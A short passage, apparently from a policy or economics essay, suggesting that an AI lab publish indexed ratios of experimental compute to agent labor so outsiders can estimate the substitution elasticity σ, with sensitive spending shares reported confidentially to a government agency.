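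A lab could also publish useful data on σ without revealing its most sensitive numbers. The regression uses only changes in the ratio of inputs, so the lab could publish an index of experimental compute per unit of agent labor, set to 100 in a starting month, and a similar index of the cost of agents' work relative to compute. Competitors would not learn the size of the lab's computing budget or how the lab divides it. A forecaster estimating how close the lab is to its ceiling would still need the share of research spending that goes to experimental compute. The lab could report that share confidentially to a government agency.
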